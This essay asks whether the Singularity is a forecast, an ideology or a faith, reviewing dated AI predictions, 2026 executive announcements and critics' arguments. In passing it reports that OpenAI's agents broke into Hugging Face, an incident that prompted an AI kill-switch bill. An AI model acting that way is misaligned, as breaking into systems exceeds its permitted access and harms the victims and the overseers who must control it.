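Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but they disagree about what it has produced. None of their opinions on this follows from the method they developed together. Hinton believes that language models understand and that AI may be extremely dangerous, while LeCun believes neither. Bengio shares Hinton's alarm about the danger, but the indicator project he joined leaves open whether AI is conscious.

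Most builders of AGI do not need a theory of consciousness. Mark Gubrud's original definition left consciousness out, and so does the intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Hutter, which counts only what an agent achieves. Searle accepted that a program could match a native speaker's answers without understanding anything. His argument does not limit what such a program could do, including designing its own successor.

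## Is the Singularity a forecast, an ideology or a faith?

In 1959, I. J. Good was guessing when machines would design better machines, and in 2026 several technology executives said the Singularity had begun. Critics suspect that people believe in it because it comforts them, unites them or helps them raise money, rather than because of evidence. Predictions with dates can be proved wrong, so they are a good place to start.

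### How the dated predictions have done

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers will be powerful enough for human-level AI by 2010 | Right about the computing power he specified, but human-level AI did not follow by then |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
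| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers will have enough power in the 2020s, and human-level AI will arrive by 2040 | Computing power roughly on schedule; the rest is not due |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI will arrive by 2029 | Three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity will arrive by 2045 | Not due |

Good's forecasts were wrong more than once. Muehlhauser (2016), who had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, traced them to their original sources. In 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the intelligence explosion. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His 1965 forecast claimed only "more probable than not", and a forecast like that can fail through bad luck, but four guesses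 that were all too early suggest a bias.

Moravec (1998) based his dates on computing power, which is much easier to extrapolate than intelligence. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* starts from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Moravec expected computers that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that launched at $999 in 2025, does about 56 trillion standard operations a second, and several times more with the less precise numbers that neural networks can use.

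His earlier dates were worse. In the 1970s he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary computing power within about ten years, but nobody started one. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's view that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware has proved much more accurate, but it gives no way to estimate how long the software will take once the hardware is ready.

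In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of his NASA paper, Vinge described what would count against his forecast. If machines could not think, or if brains were far more powerful than most people assumed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stall in about 2005, but chips kept improving by doing more calculations in parallel.

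In 2024 Kurzweil repeated his predictions for 2029 and 2045. He had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 in 2002 that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. That prediction will be fairly easy to check, but the one for 2045 will be harder because it depends on machine intelligence becoming a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence, and nobody knows how to measure that.

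Early optimism about AI was real, but Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate it. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying so. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, nearly three-quarters expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years. In a large collection of individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who read one another tend to make the same mistakes, so long lists of failures or believers are less informative than they look.

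### The announcements of 2026

| Speaker | Month | What he seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January | AI is already superhuman at many things |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May | The Singularity is near but has not begun |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July | AI progress is speeding up, with no single turning point |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August | The economy changed course on 1 January |
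| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October | AI has begun to speed up science so much that people will struggle to keep up |

Musk gave the weakest reason. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, in the summer he repeated his January claim because AI is "already superhuman at many things". Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, so some superhuman abilities are not enough to show that a turning point has arrived.

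ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman as saying on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", a moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch without taking it very seriously. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) explains that he expects gradual change as AI takes on more research, and warns readers not to take his remark as a claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that traders on the betting site Polymarket saw only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year.

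The Collison brothers run Stripe, which processes payments for more than 5 million businesses. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, first reported their letter to investors, but Patrick Collison had been using the term for months. He opened a conference on 29 April by calling the day "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). The brothers admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

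Their evidence, as Kahn reports it, was that the number of companies incorporating through a Stripe service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 customer had at the same stage. This is good evidence that starting a business has become easier, at least for the kind of company that uses Stripe. A separate analysis of US Census data found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in larger ones. However, business formation can also jump for reasons unrelated to a Singularity. Applications to start a business in the United States rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic.

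Clark made the most ambitious case, in a lecture to economists and officials at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok. He defines the Singularity as a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology as a whole, and says there is now "convincing evidence" that it has begun. His examples include AI contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. Yet he describes these as the "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier. They are evidence of what AI can do, but they don't establish that science in general has sped up, as his definition requires.

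His case is strongest in mathematics, where people may already be struggling to keep up. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that some mathematicians expect to need months or years to work through the proofs.

Hassabis was more cautious, since being in the foothills means the Singularity has not yet arrived. But Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports his estimate that AI could have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, dismissed talk of a singularity as speculation.

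### Do the announcements fit any meaning of the word?

The announcements fit *accelerating change* best. Several measures of AI progress have sped up, and so has the creation of small firms. But Kurzweil believes that technological change has accelerated throughout history, so in this sense people could have announced much the same thing about the 1990s.

An *event horizon* would make the future impossible to predict, but the speakers seem to think they can predict it. Altman expects the Singularity to be "hugely positive", and Stripe has agreed to pay billions of dollars for a start-up that it assumes will be valuable for years. Vinge would probably not have accepted their announcements either, because his Singularity requires superhuman intelligence.

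The *intelligence explosion* is the meaning with the most at stake. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but Axios points out that people still choose the research goals and check the results. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, some people took it as a sign that the explosion had started. Antena 3's *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea* cites an expert from a Fortune article who disagreed, because the models were pursuing a narrow task and did not set their own goals. An AI would not need to set its own goals to improve its successor, so this is a better argument against calling the agents superintelligent than against an explosion. The stronger objection is that nobody has yet shown that the improvements sustain themselves.

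### The case that it is a faith

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian writers who felt alienated from a corrupt world expected God to end it soon, create a perfect one, and give the faithful new bodies that would not decay. Geraci found the same pattern in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men regard the human body as badly limited, expect a transformation within a few decades, and hope to live on as software in a world of machine minds. Geraci also suggested that such promises help win prestige and money for research.

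The parallel with religion is very close in Kurzweil's case. He has written that "we will transcend our frail bodies", and he has kept his dead father's papers in the hope that a future AI can use them to recreate his father. The parallel is much weaker for Good's argument, which depends on how fast machines can improve their designs and includes no promise of new bodies or eternal life. People who warn of nuclear war or climate change also describe an approaching catastrophe and a choice that could prevent it, and the resemblance to scripture is not evidence for or against those dangers.

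Current Affairs compares the belief to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else, and concludes that "what begins in rationalism ends in faith". Nick Bostrom once estimated that the universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, removing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of extinction would save 10³⁴ lives on average, far more than everyone alive today. With numbers this large, a lack of evidence would hardly matter.

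This is a serious objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but many people who worry about AI don't rely on them. The forecasting blog Telling the Future quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate may be far too high, but if it were right, the danger would deserve urgent attention even counting only people alive today.

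Believers have also changed their minds more than one would expect if the Singularity were a faith. Good and Moravec revised their predicted dates, and Eliezer Yudkowsky went from trying to hasten the Singularity to warning against it. But most have continued to expect that superhuman AI will come eventually. A missed date is only weak evidence against that, so their persistence could reflect either dogma or a reasonable forecast.

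### The case that it is an ideology

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broader charge that seven ideologies are largely one movement, with the same leaders and funders, and that this movement drives the race to build AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligent machines will spread through the universe and remake it, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

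They trace the whole bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The link is real in some cases. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of their paper, notes that the biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. It also describes 1996 messages in which leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence.

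Gebru and Torres think this heritage still does harm. In their view, people who dream of a perfect future neglect those whom AI hurts now, such as Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. They also object to AGI as an engineering project. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a particular use, but a system meant to do everything has no definite list of tests to pass. They want developers to build systems with a clear purpose instead. This objection does not depend on the history of eugenics, and it is probably the most useful part of their case.

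An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Chemistry owes a good deal to alchemy, but we judge it by experiments. Origins matter more, though, when outsiders have to rely on believers' judgement. Anyone can check a published test score, whatever the developer believes. But if a company keeps its best evidence secret and asks for trust, it is reasonable to ask what its leaders wanted to be true.

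The supposed movement is also deeply divided. Altman told his podcast host that some rival companies' visions of the future were "quite terrifying". Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence and has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Gebru and Torres answer that promises of paradise and warnings of doom both help to justify building AGI, because the builders say that only they can do it safely. That describes some companies well, but not Yudkowsky. Connections between people can also mislead. Globaia's funding list puts a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, under Musk's company xAI because the centre's director advises xAI.

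Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, combines the religious and political criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that treats every problem as one technology can solve, suits companies that need endless growth, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. He also objects that exponential trends always end. This is a strong argument against extending Kurzweil's curves indefinitely, but it does not rule out a few years of very fast progress before they end.

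### Who profits from the idea?

Stripe is a good example of the commercial motive. It counts 88% of the companies on a Forbes list of leading AI businesses as customers, and its letter accompanied the news that it was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* gives one reported price as $7.5 billion, almost six times the start-up's valuation in May. Investors who believe the Singularity began on 1 January will find that price easier to accept.

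AI developers have even more to gain, since almost any spending seems justified if it could give them control of the last invention humanity will need. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence has already raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. The vagueness of the term helps developers justify such spending, because nobody can show that the Singularity has failed to begin if it can mean anything from a rise in new companies to the end of human control.

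But some believers have asked for restraint, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Dario Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, let in outside safety organisations and support international agreements. Altman backed the proposal and promised to give such organisations access to OpenAI's models, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

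The executives' statements are weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation. An industry-wide slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. A better test is whether a company accepts a limit that hurts its business when its rivals do not.

### Effects on policy

Critics fear that governments will accept extreme measures if they believe everything is at stake. Current Affairs cites a 2018 paper in which Bostrom considered fitting everyone with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor for signs of dangerous activity. He said the name was ironic, but estimated the cost at less than 1% of world output and put most of the drawbacks in a footnote.

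Governments have done much less. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to let the federal government evaluate products before a wider release. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms. The bill was a response to an actual incident, and people can support it without believing in the Singularity.

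The idea has had a clearer effect on the language of policy. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its title uses a term that transhumanists once debated on mailing lists, but its measures are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all familiar from bank regulation. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.
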